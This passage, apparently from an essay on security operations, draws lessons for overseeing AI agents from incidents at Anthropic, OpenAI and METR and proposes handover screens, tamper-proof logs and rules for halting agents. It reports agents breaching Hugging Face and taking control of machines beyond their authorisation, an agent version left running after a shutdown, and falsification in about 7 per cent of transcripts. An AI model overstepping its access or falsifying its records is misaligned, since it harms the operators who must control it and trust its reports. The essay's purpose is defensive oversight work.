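Every run in Anthropic's incidents lasted longer than an eight-hour shift, and the longest lasted more than four shifts. An operator may therefore take over an agent that someone else authorised, after someone else has dismissed some of its alerts.

OpenAI's case shows how information can be lost between teams. One team had seen the unauthorised messages in May, and the responders on June 27 had linked their alert to the same kind of activity. But the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. They repaired the service, and the agents regained internet access the day after evaluations resumed.

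A handover screen could prevent some of this by showing:

- which agents are still running, with their scope, current access and expiry times;
- which alerts the last shift dismissed, and why;
- which requests it refused, and whether the agent has tried another way since;
- which machines or accounts it cut off, and who can restore them;
- who can halt each agent now.

This list is inferred from what went wrong at OpenAI, not from a trial. Software should fill in most of it, because nobody starting a shift can read hours of logs. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes. The records should also be stored where the agent cannot change them, since METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The outgoing operator can then add what the logs don't contain,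 such as that the accountant is at a conference.

The incoming operator should also have to renew or withdraw any wide access.

### Authority to halt

OpenAI has since changed its rules. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers, and plans to specify who may halt an activity and who may approve its restart.

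The main improvement is that a run now pauses when staff are uncertain about an alert. On June 27, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have helped only if the people paged had stopped the run.

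A halt also has to reach every copy of the agent. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the family of models behind the attack by July 23, but then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. An operator needs a complete list of running agents next to the stop button.

A SOC cannot adopt the same rules unchanged, because stopping a defensive agent may help the intruder. The operator should be able to restrict the agent to read-only access, or stop it completely if it may have been manipulated. Machines already isolated should stay isolated in both cases. An hour for notification and assessment may also be too long. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours, but an intruder who already has an employee's password could copy payroll data in minutes.

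The SOC should therefore decide in advance who can act alone. In the login case, the operator on shift at two in the morning could be allowed to halt the agent and isolate the accountant's laptop immediately, but have to wake a manager before shutting down the payroll server.
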